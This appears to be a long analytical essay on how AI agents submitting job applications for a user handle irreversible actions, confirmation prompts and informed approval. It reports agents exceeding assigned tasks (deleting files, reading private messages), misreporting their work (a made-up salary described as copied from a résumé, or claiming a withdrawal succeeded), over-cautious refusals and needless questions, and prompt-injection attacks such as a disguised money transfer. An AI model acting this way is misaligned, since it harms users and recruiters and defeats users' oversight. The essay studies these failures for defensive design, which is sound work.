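Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, studied what happens when others have already acted on a mistaken step. A customer returns a purchase, but the shop has already ordered a replacement from its supplier and added the customer to its mailing list. The refund doesn't cancel the order or take the customer off the list, so the shop needs a policy for each. Similarly, withdrawing Ruth's unwanted Tuesday application doesn't put the other candidate back on the shortlist, and Ruth will probably stay on the mailing list because the assistant left the box ticked.

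According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. But *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. A more basic obstacle is that the employer decides which compensating actions exist on its website.

The table grades some common cases, assuming that someone notices the mistake within a day.

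| Mistaken submission | Can the record be deleted? | Best repair | Can the recipient be made not to know? | Can the legal effect be cancelled? | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted application, withdrawn before anyone reads it | Only by the employer | Withdrawal | In practice, yes | Ends the candidacy, but not the certification | Very low |
| Duplicate application | Only by the employer | Tell the recruiter which copy to keep | No | Rarely any to cancel | Low, mostly the recruiter's time |
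| Wrong salary figure, already read | Perhaps, but it hardly helps | Send a correction | No | Usually none before a contract | Low to medium |
| Attempt used up under an application cap | Deletion may not restore the attempt | Ask for an exception, or wait | Not relevant | Not relevant | Medium, or high if the right job appears next week |
| Identity data sent to a fake job posting | No | Replace documents, watch accounts | No | Only by disputing each fraud | High and open-ended |
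| Wrong booking | Usually stays as "cancelled" | Cancel or change it | No, but this rarely matters | Often, on the booking's terms | The fee, or the full price |
| Public comment under the user's name | Depends on the site, and copies may survive | Post a correction | No | Depends on what it said | Low to high |

### What applicant tracking systems allow

Employers differ most in whether they let applicants correct an application. USAJOBS, the US government's job site, lets them edit one until the closing date, according to its *How to edit an application*. The State of Tennessee's *How do I withdraw my application* tells applicants that they can't edit or withdraw an application, and that they should ignore further messages if they are no longer interested.

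Other systems allow some changes. Applicants can add documents but not replace those already sent, according to softgarden's *How Can Applicants Independently Edit or Withdraw Their Application After Submitting It?*. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's Workday guide for recruiters, *Update Candidate Application* (2025), states that applicants can only view or withdraw what they sent, but a recruiter can edit parts of it for them. Greenhouse can't change a mistaken email address on a submitted application, so the applicant has to contact the employer or apply again.

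Withdrawing an application usually changes its status but doesn't delete the record. Workday's *Steps* (2024), a guide for administrators, says employers choose the stages at which outside applicants see a "Withdraw" button. Oracle's *Allow Candidates with Withdrawn Job Applications to Reapply* describes an optional setting under which a new application carries a notice that the person has applied before. Recruiters can still open the withdrawn application, which keeps its answers to screening questions. If an applicant withdrew an application with an invented salary and sent a corrected one, the recruiter could compare the two figures.

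On Greenhouse, only the employer can withdraw an application. Applicants can mark an application "Inactive" in their portal, but this only affects their own list, and deleting the portal account doesn't withdraw applications either. An assistant told to withdraw an application could easily do one of these and report success. On the student job site Handshake, applicants to employers that use Greenhouse see a notice before they submit that they will need to contact the employer to withdraw, according to Handshake's *General requirements for withdrawing an application*.

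Withdrawing an application and applying again can fix a mistake on some sites but end the applicant's candidacy on others. The State of Wisconsin says this is the only way to update an application, though the applicant then appears twice in the recruiter's list. The Victorian Government in Australia also recommends it, but only while the advertisement is live, because anyone who withdraws later is no longer considered.

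An applicant who withdraws on softgarden can't apply for the same job again, and even the company's technical support can't restore the application. According to Kallidus' *How to withdraw an application?*, its applicants can't reapply either, but a recruiter can reinstate the original application. SAP's *Candidates are able to resubmit their Applications after withdrawing* describes two set-ups. In the simpler one, choosing to resubmit immediately sends the old application again, with no chance to change it. An assistant that used Wisconsin's method everywhere would end Ruth's candidacy on softgarden and send the same wrong salary twice in this SAP set-up. It needs to check the employer's rules before withdrawing an application.

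### How often mistakes last

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) contains an early count of lasting mistakes. Operator was a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and 8 of them were easy to reverse within a few minutes. OpenAI described the other 5 as to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

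- an email sent to the wrong recipient
- email labels wrongly removed in bulk
- a second case of the same labelling error
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- the wrong item in a food delivery order

The user can correct the reminder in seconds after noticing the wrong date, but may not notice until after missing a dose, which is presumably why it is on the list. An error on a job form can also go unnoticed, since Ruth may never see what the assistant wrote. Of the five items on the list, only the misdirected email clearly affected someone else.

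With five errors in 100 prompts, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. The model was also an early one without safeguards, so the count is now mainly of historical interest.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes the risk that the agent will type personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. Testers manually tried 8 tasks with a high risk of mistaken sharing, and the agent passed all 8.

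A test of eight tasks can rule out only very high leak rates. An agent that wrongly shared data on 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time (0.7⁸), and one that did so on 5% would pass about two times in three. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure. Even a 1% rate would mean about two leaks for a user who sent 200 applications, the average that ERE Weekly reported for Laboro. However, the tasks were chosen to be risky, so the rate on ordinary forms is probably lower.

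### Agents that learn by trying things

Some web agents use *tree search*. The agent tries a promising action from several possible ones and, if it doesn't help, returns to an earlier page to try another. This works well for finding a page in a confusing menu. But if the agent submits Ruth's form with one salary, then goes back and submits it with another, the company gets two applications.

The form may look untouched when the agent returns to it, but *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts an earlier state as restored only if repeating the same later actions produces the same outcome. Ruth's form fails this test because pressing submit now creates a second application. In the paper's tests on desktop tasks, agents rarely restored an earlier state unprompted. Giving an agent an explicit recovery procedure raised its success more than tenfold, but no such procedure can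 remove an application from an employer's database.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) describes a tree-search agent that separates *safe* actions from *destructive* ones. Safe actions change only temporary state, such as the scroll position or a tick-box on an unsent form. Destructive actions change something that persists, such as data on a server. Submitting a form therefore counts as destructive, even when the user asked for it.

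Before acting, the agent makes a quick guess about whether the action is destructive. It treats links as safe and most buttons and the Enter key as potentially destructive. Buttons with labels like "back" or "search" are exceptions. After acting, it checks which requests the browser sent. It takes GET as a sign that nothing lasting happened, and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE as a sign that something did. If the action was destructive, the agent discards every earlier state and starts a new search from the current page. It also puts off destructive actions while safe ones still look useful.

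Only about 37% of the actions flagged beforehand turned out to be destructive. That is acceptable for a search program, which just tries something else first, but so many false alarms would annoy a user. Missed cases are more worrying, and both checks would have missed the ordinary links on Backpack that deleted pages in response to GET requests.

The benefit for task success is modest. On 155 test tasks, adding plain tree search to an agent that didn't backtrack lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks. Adding recognition of destructive actions and a quicker way to return to earlier pages left the rate unchanged. The rate rose to 58.7% when the agent also used the distinction between destructive and other actions to choose what to try first, and to 60% when it tested its route back to earlier pages in a separate tab. These scores don't measure the main benefit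 on a real site, which is that recruiters don't receive applications the agent submits while exploring.

### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a general argument for extra caution before irreversible actions. A society that leaves a wild area alone can still develop it later, but it can't easily restore the area after development. If the society may learn more about what the area is worth, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This is true even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk.

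Ruth's assistant faces a small version of this choice when it doesn't know what salary she wants. Let V be the value to her of a correct application, p the chance that a guessed salary is wrong, and L the residual loss if it is. Let q be the chance that the vacancy closes before she answers, and c the cost of interrupting her. Then

value of applying now = V − pL

value of asking first = (1 − q)V − c

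and asking is better if pL > qV + c.

Suppose a correct application is worth $300 to Ruth, the assistant's guess at a figure has a 40% chance of being wrong, and a wrong figure would cost her $200. Guessing then has an expected cost of $80. Suppose also that asking her carries a 2% chance of missing the vacancy and the interruption costs her $1. Asking then has an expected cost of $7, so the assistant should ask.

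If the applicant could correct the figure later for $5 worth of effort, guessing would cost only $2, and the assistant should apply now and tell her what it guessed. So on a site like USAJOBS, applying early can leave her with more options than waiting.

Missing a deadline is also irreversible. If the vacancy closes tonight and Ruth is asleep, q is 1, and asking costs her the whole $300. Arrow and Fisher's argument depends on waiting being reversible, as it is for the wild area, which can still be developed later. When there is a deadline, irreversibility alone favours neither choice, and the assistant has to compare the two losses. Closing dates are also unreliable, because some employers stop accepting applications early when they receive too many.

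The objection is a good argument against a rule that an assistant must always wait before an irreversible step, but a much weaker defence of guessing. The assistant can often avoid choosing between waiting and guessing by asking Ruth about salary and permits before it starts looking for jobs, or by writing "negotiable" where the form accepts it. L should also include losses to other people, such as the recruiter who interviews someone without a permit. If the form asks for a passport scan, the possible loss is large enough to outweigh most deadlines, especially since a scammer can invent a deadline to hurry people.

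### Drafts, delays and undo windows

The easiest remedy is to stop before submitting. iCIMS, another applicant tracking system, offers applicants a "Finish Later" button beside "Submit", so an assistant could save its work there while it waits for Ruth's answer. Leaving the form open in a browser tab is less reliable. Waghmare and Sufi found that after a tab closed, a browser could recover text in a simple box but lose text in a more elaborate editor. Saving a draft on the employer's site, however, puts some of Ruth's data on the site's server before she has approved anything.

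A delay goes further by holding a completed application for, say, 12 hours before sending it. During that time Ruth can cancel it in all four senses, because the employer has received nothing. She could have cancelled Tuesday's unwanted application this way, but only if she had looked at the queue after accepting the other job. The site may also log her out or close the vacancy while the application waits.

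An *undo window* is a period after an action in which the user can take it back. Email programs usually simulate one by waiting some seconds before sending the message. A true undo window on a job form would need the employer's help. For example, the employer could hide new applications from recruiters for an hour.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for running agents' actions that is built around undoing them. It argues that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check a plan, so an agent could act first and let the user reverse the action. For databases, GoEX can hold changes open until the user commits them or rolls them back. For other online services, it can have a language model write a reverse action, and then record whether that action worked. Patil and colleagues accept that this gives no guarantee, but want the model "to be wrong at most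 once".

A single mistaken withdrawal on softgarden would end Ruth's chance of getting the job, whereas one wrong attempt at deleting a chat message may be tolerable. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that sending an email "isn't really reversible". Submitting a job application is more like sending an email than making a database change that is still waiting for approval.

When an action can't be undone, GoEX relies on *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can do. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. For job applications, this is probably the best protection against the worst case in the table, since an assistant without access to Ruth's passport scan can't send it to a fake employer.

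Patil and colleagues also suggest that online services offer a "dry run", which previews the result of an action without carrying it out. On the freight company's site, a dry run could show Ruth the exact record the company would store, including her place on the mailing list.

Assistants should be careful about what they label "undo". *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes that an agent's rollback screen preview what the agent can restore and clearly mark the effects it can't reverse. After a job application, an accurate button label would be "Ask the employer to withdraw this", with a warning if the applicant could not apply again.

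## When the assistant should stop and ask

A mistake on Ruth's form is easiest to fix before the assistant presses submit. A *confirmation* is a pause in which the assistant asks the user to approve a particular action before taking it. If the assistant asked before every click, Ruth could fill in the form faster herself, so someone has to decide which actions need confirmation.

### Watching, refusing and handing over

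In a heading in *Introducing dots*, the launch post for its personal agents, OpenAI assures users that they are always in control. Control can mean several things besides confirmation, and they protect Ruth in quite different ways.

With a *standing authorisation*, the user gives permission once, in advance, for a class of actions, such as "apply to any bookkeeping job within 20 miles that pays at least $50,000". The assistant then works out which jobs qualify, and the user may not see any of the applications before they go out.

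Supervision means that the user watches the assistant work and can interrupt it. Operator, OpenAI's early web agent, enforced this on certain sites, such as email services, with a feature called *watch mode*. According to OpenAI, it paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's abilities in July 2025, kept watch mode on for the rest of the task once it was working in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account. Watch mode keeps the user present but doesn't prompt the user to confirm anything, so someone who isn't paying attention can still let the assistant submit an application with the wrong salary.

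An assistant can also refuse a task. Operator's rules prohibited buying and selling stocks, for example. On an artificial test set, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to. ChatGPT agent was also supposed to refuse high-stakes decisions about employment, housing or credit based on highly sensitive personal data, and OpenAI reported that it passed all 10 manual tests of this. That rule would presumably stop an employer from using the agent to sort applicants by their medical history, but it wouldn't stop Ruth from using it to apply.

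Finally, the assistant can hand a step to the user. ChatGPT agent had a "takeover mode" in which users typed in passwords and payment details themselves, according to Futurism's *OpenAI's New AI Agent Takes One Hour to Order Food*. On a job form, the natural steps to hand over are the certification box and the submit button, roughly as autofill tools already do. Ruth then knows that she ticked the box herself, but she has to be present for every application.

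### When a question is worth the interruption

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes a general way for software to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could add the meetings it mentioned to a calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this and compared the expected value of each option. It acted when the probability was very high, asked when it was moderate, and did nothing when it was low.

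The same kind of comparison works for a completed form. Let p be the chance that the form contains an error, L the residual loss if the error goes out, and c the cost of interrupting the user. Let d be the chance that she would catch the error if the assistant showed her the form. Then

expected loss without asking = pL

expected loss with asking = c + p(1 − d)L

and the assistant should ask if

p × d × L > c

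If waiting for an answer might mean missing a deadline, the expected cost of that belongs on the right-hand side as well.

The earlier comparison between guessing Ruth's desired salary and asking her for it could reasonably leave out d, because she can hardly get "What salary do you want?" wrong. Approving a finished form is harder, since she has to notice one wrong figure among many correct answers. Interrupting her is therefore more useful if the assistant asks about the one answer it is unsure of than if it asks her to approve the whole form.

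Suppose the assistant is filling in a routine job application for Ruth. It has copied every answer from her résumé, and the employer lets applicants edit their forms until the closing date. If there is a 3% chance of an error, Ruth would catch half of such errors when asked, a mistake would cost her $20 and an interruption would cost her $1, then asking would save her an average of 0.03 × 0.5 × $20, or 30 cents. That is less than the cost of the interruption, so the assistant should submit the form and tell her afterwards.

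Suppose the form has a box certifying that everything in it is true, and the employer allows no changes. The chance of an error is still 3%, and Ruth is no better at spotting one. But an employer who finds a false answer on a certified form may take it for a lie and withdraw a job offer, so suppose a mistake would now cost her $2,000 on average. Asking would save 0.03 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $30, so the assistant should ask.

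These figures are invented, and nobody knows p or d to the nearest percentage point, but the conclusions do not depend much on exact values. For the certification box, the assistant should still ask even if the error rate were nearly 30 times lower. In the routine case, asking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than about $67.

The burden of an interruption is more than the seconds it takes to press "yes". Isa Fulford, who led the research on ChatGPT agent, told Wired that the agent took almost an hour to order cupcakes. Futurism complained that a user who has to approve the last step of a job like that can't simply walk away. An assistant can reduce this burden by holding ten finished applications and showing them to Ruth together in the evening, although she may read the tenth less carefully than the first.

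Sometimes asking isn't enough. Suppose a job posting has a 5% chance of being fake, the form requires a passport scan, and a stolen identity would cost Ruth $10,000. The posting looks real, so she would recognise a fake only 2% of the time. Asking her would save an expected $10 (0.05 × 0.02 × $10,000), which is more than the $1 cost of interrupting her. But the remaining expected loss would be $490, and the application is worth only $300 to her. The assistant should therefore withhold the scan until someone has checked that the employer is real. The rule can't identify cases like this because it only compares submitting with and without asking, and leaves out the option of not submitting.

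### Losses the user doesn't bear

So far L has included only Ruth's losses. Suppose the assistant may have answered the work-permit question wrongly on a form with no certification box. If the answer is wrong, Ruth loses $10 worth of time at a pointless interview, and the recruiters lose $60 worth. The chance of an error is 5%, and Ruth would catch it 80% of the time.

Asking Ruth saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × $10, or 40 cents, which is less than the $1 interruption, but including the recruiters' losses raises the saving to $2.80 and makes asking worthwhile. If she turns this question off in her settings, she gains 60 cents per application and the recruiters lose $2.40. Over 200 applications, she gains $120 and they lose $480. She could choose this without being unusually selfish, because the setting shows her only the interruptions.

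Ruth may also fail to prevent harm to others even when the assistant asks her. She will probably correct a salary that is too low, but if the assistant asks whether to send a second copy of an application, she may well say yes, thinking that it can't hurt. In the formula, d is the chance that she prevents the loss, which depends on whether she wants to prevent it. So for losses to others, the maker needs minimum safeguards that users can't switch off. For some actions, such as sending duplicates, a limit works better than asking.

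If a company ignores the effects on other people in deciding when its assistant should stop and ask, it values a recruiter's time at zero. That is a reason to count those effects, even though the company can't reliably estimate the value of that time and will lose customers to competitors whose assistants don't ask extra questions for other people's sake.

### What OpenAI's assistants ask about

When OpenAI designed Operator, it sorted the goals users might have, and the steps the agent might take towards them, by how much harm they could do "to the user or others" and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator could search for shoes without asking, but it had to ask before completing the purchase because it might buy the wrong pair. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

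The general principle was that the agent should ask before finalising anything that affects "the state of the world", which includes submitting a job application. Under that wording, Operator should have asked Ruth before submitting each application. OpenAI used the same test for ChatGPT agent, so it should have asked her too.

In OpenAI's published examples, Operator also asks for confirmation at the right point, after preparing an action but before taking it. When asked to request a password reset, it drafted the email, left it open on the screen and asked whether to send it. When asked to delete a folder's worth of notifications, it selected them before asking whether to go ahead. In both cases the user could see exactly what she was approving. The single "fill" action in Monjur and colleagues' benchmark gives the user no such chance to review.

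By April 2026, OpenAI had split its rules into two policies, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A platform-level policy covers high-risk actions, and OpenAI can change it quickly if it finds a problem. Developers who build on the model can adjust a separate confirmation policy to require more or fewer confirmations.

This makes sense for a company that uses the model to fill in its own internal forms, where questions would be pointless. But with an auto-apply service, whether the model asks Ruth a question may depend on a developer who is selling convenience. That developer has the same reason as Ruth to ignore the recruiter's losses, and a further reason to ignore some of Ruth's. The developer decides unless submitting an application counts as high-risk, in which case OpenAI's policy should still make the model ask.

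Dots, which OpenAI launched on September 29, 2026, let users decide some of this themselves. They have built-in rules on when to act alone and when to ask for approval, and users can add other actions that need approval, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. When a dot does background research that nobody requested, it can use only read-only tools, so it can't send messages or control a browser. This limit protects recruiters better than a confirmation rule does, because it works even if the model fails to identify an important action. During such research, a dot might find Ruth a vacancy, but it couldn't apply for it.

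OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists a separate check before dots act. A second check is useful because an attacker may have fooled the model that decides whether to ask. One method is *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in a web page, such as a job advertisement, and meant to redirect the agent. An agent that has accepted an instruction to send Ruth's address somewhere may also have accepted one not to mention it. OpenAI reported that, in tests, ChatGPT agent's model resisted 78% of prompt injections designed to extract information from its current conversation, and 67% of those that required it to fetch the information first. The test cases were deliberately hard, and the scores exclude the product's other defences.

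Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, said in October that the company had been criticized because Dots' conservative settings made the assistant constantly ask for permission, according to Chaco Prensa's *OpenAI busca ampliar su nuevo asistente dots* (2026). On December 2, OpenAI announced that a dot was now less likely to ask for permission "you've already given" but would still check before important actions, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026).

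Purchases are the clearest case for stopping to ask. Since November, a trial feature called ChatGPT Wallet has let some users' dots pay at a checkout. The user can review the items and the total, then approve with a face scan or fingerprint, which leaves a record, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that notices a television has dropped in price and starts a refund request once the user approves.

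Ruth can't tell whether the phrase "important actions" includes a job application. If she told her dot last week to help her find work, it also isn't clear what permission she has "already given". She can settle this with a custom rule, but only if she thinks of it before the first application goes out.

### How often they ask when they should

A policy helps only if the model follows it. *Confirmation recall* measures how often the assistant asks for confirmation when it should. OpenAI has published scores for several of its models.

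| Model | Published | General | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator at launch | January 2025 | 92% | | |
| Operator with GPT-4o | July 2025 | 90.8% | | |
| Operator with o3 | July 2025 | 92.1% | | |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
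| GPT-5.4 Thinking | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The rows from different dates aren't strictly comparable. The launch test for Operator had 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and the later tests may have used different tasks. OpenAI doesn't name the measure used for the April 2026 scores, though it is presumably recall too. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the apparent failures were scoring errors. Even on a fixed set of 607 tasks, chance could move a score of 92% by about two points either way.

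So the general score may not have improved in 15 months, while the models became far more capable. The scores for payments and important messages are much higher, possibly because those actions are easier to recognise or because OpenAI worked harder on them.

If the 94% carried over to job applications, an assistant that was supposed to ask Ruth about each of 200 applications would send about 12 without asking. If an application counts as a high-stakes message, GPT-5.5's 98% would reduce that to about 4. The misses might also cluster. A model that doesn't recognise the submit button on one applicant tracking system will probably miss it for every employer that uses the system, so one user might have no applications sent without being asked, and another might have dozens.

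An application submitted without asking may still be correct. At the 3% error rate from the earlier example, the 12 applications the assistant submitted without asking would contain about 0.4 errors in total. The 188 it did ask about would contain between 5 and 6, and if Ruth caught half of those, nearly 3 would go out with her approval. On these figures, she would miss about eight times as many errors as would go out because the assistant failed to ask. Making errors easier to see would help her much more than raising recall from 94% to 100%.

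OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. The reduction in expected loss equals recall (how often the assistant asks for confirmation when it should) multiplied by the share of displayed mistakes that users catch. With a recall of 92%, users must catch about 98% of those mistakes to achieve a 90% reduction. That rate is plausible for misaddressed emails but optimistic for long forms. If users caught half the mistakes, the reduction would be 46%.

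Recall also doesn't count needless questions, so an assistant could score 100% by asking before every click. A test also needs to measure *precision*, the share of the assistant's questions that were worth asking, but none of the scores in the table comes with a precision figure. OpenAI did measure the equivalent problem for refusals. On harmless prompts designed to trigger refusals, Operator avoided refusing 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, and OpenAI said it had deliberately made Operator especially cautious. If Operator was equally cautious about confirmations, that would explain why some users complained, according to Futurism, that it kept asking for help with things it should have managed alone.

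Needless questions can cost more than the errors they are meant to prevent. If an assistant asked Ruth three needless questions per application, at $1 each, they would cost her $600 over 200 applications. In the routine case above, submitting every error uncorrected would cost her 200 × 0.03 × $20, or $120. She would be right to turn the questions off, but she would probably turn off the useful ones too.

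### Recognising the click that matters

An assistant has to recognise a consequential action before it can ask about it. The most detailed public test of this is by Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, who collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for anything that changed its state, and gave each action one of three labels:

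- **Safe** actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as typing a review without posting it.
- **Low-risk** actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a shopping cart.
- **High-risk** actions have significant or irreversible effects, may affect others, or carry legal, financial or ethical risks. Examples include sending an email and booking a test drive.

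Under these definitions, filling in the fields of Ruth's application would be safe, and submitting it would be high-risk. The definitions don't clearly cover an action that is easily reversed but affects someone else, such as submitting an application that Ruth withdraws before anyone reads it. An annotator would probably label it high-risk, because the low-risk group excludes anything that affects others.

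Zheng and colleagues then showed models a page and a proposed click, and asked them to label the click. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy of the models without special training, at 57.5%. Most of the models identified fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, was more accurate overall than most but tended to underestimate the risk. It identified only 26% to 51% of the high-risk actions, depending on the group of sites and whether it saw a screenshot or text.

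In one set-up, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught far more of the high-risk actions, between 64% and 80%. But it correctly labelled only 7% to 22% of the low-risk ones, probably because it rated many of them as high-risk. An assistant built on it would have asked Ruth before changing the page's language.

Before training on the data, a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, caught about a fifth of high-risk actions. After training, it caught between 83% and 90% on three of the four groups of test sites, and 67% on the fourth, which contained social and entertainment sites unlike any in its training data. Job forms vary a lot between employers, so a guard trained on a handful of them may also miss more high-risk actions on unfamiliar forms.

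These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an assistant released in late 2026 would do. OpenAI's 94% for GPT-5.5 is far higher, but the tests differ in more than the model. GPT-5.5 was trained on OpenAI's confirmation policy and received it in its instructions. Zheng and colleagues tested models without such training, gave them only definitions and examples, and asked them to judge one click at a time. They considered even 95% recall too low for payments and legal commitments, because the model would miss one risky action in 20.

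The kinds of errors models made will probably stay relevant longer than their scores. Models often warned in the middle of a task, for example while filling in a US passport application, although nothing would happen until the final "Submit". They also treated a "Checkout" button as a purchase when it only opened the next page. On a job form, both errors would lead to needless questions. But an assistant can't safely assume that only the last click matters, because "Next" also sends data on some forms, and a model can't always tell which ones from the button's label.

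Zheng and colleagues' design lets users choose whether the agent pauses only for high-risk actions or for low-risk ones too. When it pauses, the user can approve the action, reject it so that the agent looks for a safer one, or take over and do it differently. Choosing this threshold is a simple version of setting c, and Ruth would again be tempted to consider only herself when setting it.

### One instruction, two hundred applications

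Auto-apply services often ask for no confirmation once the user has set some criteria. The case for letting one instruction cover hundreds of applications rests on four premises:

1. Ruth is entitled to decide which employers receive her details.
2. People can approve a class of actions in advance without approving each one.
3. Her instruction makes clear which actions belong to the class.
4. Her reasons for giving it still hold when each application goes out.

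Few people would dispute that Ruth may decide where her details go. But that gives her no say over how recruiters spend their time, so it doesn't justify sending as many applications as she likes.

Someone who sets up a monthly rent payment approves every payment in advance and doesn't expect the bank to ask again each month. This works because the payee and the amount are fixed. But with job applications, each employer asks its own questions, and the answers often don't exist yet when Ruth gives the instruction.

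This makes the third premise the weakest. "Apply to any bookkeeping job within 20 miles that pays at least $50,000" specifies fairly well which jobs to apply for, but not how to answer the questions on the forms. If a form asks for her expected salary and the assistant enters $50,000, it presents the least she would consider as the salary she is asking for. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* warns about the same mistake in shopping, where a $100 budget for a coffee maker isn't permission to buy one. The guide also recommends telling a dot that approval of one message doesn't extend to later ones, evidently because users can't trust the assistant to assume this.

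The fourth premise fails whenever circumstances change and Ruth forgets to mention it, as with Tuesday's unwanted application to the freight company. An expiry date or a maximum number of applications doesn't prevent this, but it limits the damage. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI similarly intends to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance. A spending limit is convenient because it also caps the loss. A cap of 20 applications limits how many recruiters an assistant can bother, but not the harm a single false answer can do.

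Asking a few questions at the start can save more than asking Ruth to confirm every application. Suppose many of the forms contain questions that her résumé doesn't answer, so that each application has a 10% chance of an error costing $20. Over 200 applications, the expected loss is $400. If confirming each one costs her $1 and catches half the errors, she spends $200 to save $200. If the assistant instead spends ten minutes at the start asking about her salary, work permit, notice period and the employers she wants to avoid, that costs her perhaps $10. If the answers reduce the chance of an error to 2%, they save $320. Confirming every application after that would cost another $200 and save only $40.

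Asking Ruth 200 times would be a burden, as defenders of standing authorisation say, but their critics are right that a sentence of search criteria isn't enough. Ruth can reasonably authorise in advance any application that can be answered entirely from facts she has already supplied, up to a set number and until a set date. If those facts don't answer a question, the authorisation doesn't cover it, and the assistant should ask her only that question, as the agent in the *Fara-1.5* example did.

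A certification box needs separate treatment because it makes any error more harmful and because Ruth can't check answers that haven't been written yet. She could cover all this with a custom rule for a dot: "Submit only if every answer comes from the profile I approved, stop after 20 applications or at the end of January, and always ask before ticking a box that certifies anything." Ordinary software could enforce the limits on number and date, since they need no judgement. It could also compare most answers with the profile word for word, so that a made-up salary would stop the application even if the model didn't flag it.

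## What makes an approval informed

Confirmation recall measures how often an assistant asks when it should, but not how often the user knows what she is approving. Even an assistant that always asks can get many uninformed approvals. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action, and each request described the action in plain words, including any recipient or amount of money. They still allowed 40% of the actions that the tasks didn't call for. About a third let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and about a third let it read private messages.

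The day was fictional, so a careless click had no real consequences. Some participants may also have liked the extra help, since 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But participants reported feeling firmly in control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of being in control.

Ruth's approval of a job application is informed if:

1. She sees what the assistant will send, who will receive it, and what else will follow from sending it.
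2. The description is accurate.
3. She has the time and a reason to read it.
4. Saying no costs her little.

Each condition affects d, the chance that Ruth catches an error in a form the assistant shows her. She needs an accurate notice and has to read it carefully, which she is unlikely to do if it is the fortieth that day.

Many approval requests don't show the consequences of approving them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and users' files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

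The prompt "Submit application?" is just as unclear. On the freight company's form, approving it submits a salary figure, an answer about a work permit and a certification, and adds Ruth to a mailing list. Submitting may also use up one of a limited number of attempts, and Ruth may not be able to edit her answers later.

### Reading the form instead of the label

Assistants usually describe a pending action in words that the model wrote or copied from the page. Either kind of description can be wrong by accident. For example, a model may make up a salary and then report that it filled in the form from the applicant's résumé. Someone can also make the description wrong on purpose, through prompt injection or a misleading label.

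*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to save a money transfer as a draft. The page's only button reads "Save draft", but hidden form fields make it transfer 5,000 to a stranger. A notice based on the button's label describes the action as saving a draft, so the user approves it.

Their approval card takes its information from the form. Just before the agent submits the form, ordinary software reads where it will go and any recipient, amount or file in it, and compares these with the user's instruction. The card warns the user if the instruction doesn't mention the recipient or the amount, or if the user only asked for information. The browser displays the card in its own interface, where the page can't alter it, and the default answer is "Deny". After the user approves, the software checks the outgoing request and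 stops it if the recipient or amount has changed.

Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 honest tasks, in 293 trials across five models. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval step, 72% with a notice based on the page's label, and never with the card. Agents completed about as many honest tasks with the card (78%) as with no approval step (80%).

These tests used a simulated user instead of people. It refused everything the card marked as risky and believed harmless-looking labels when there was no card. The zero therefore means that the card flagged every attack that reached the approval step. Real users would let some attacks through, as Yan's participants did even when shown accurate descriptions.

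The published version would also need changes for job forms. It recognises amounts by words such as "price" and "total", so it would leave out Ruth's expected salary. It treats any email address in a form as a possible recipient, so it might list her own. The true destination might be an applicant tracking system whose name she doesn't recognise. If the job posting were fake, the card would correctly show the scammer's site as the destination.

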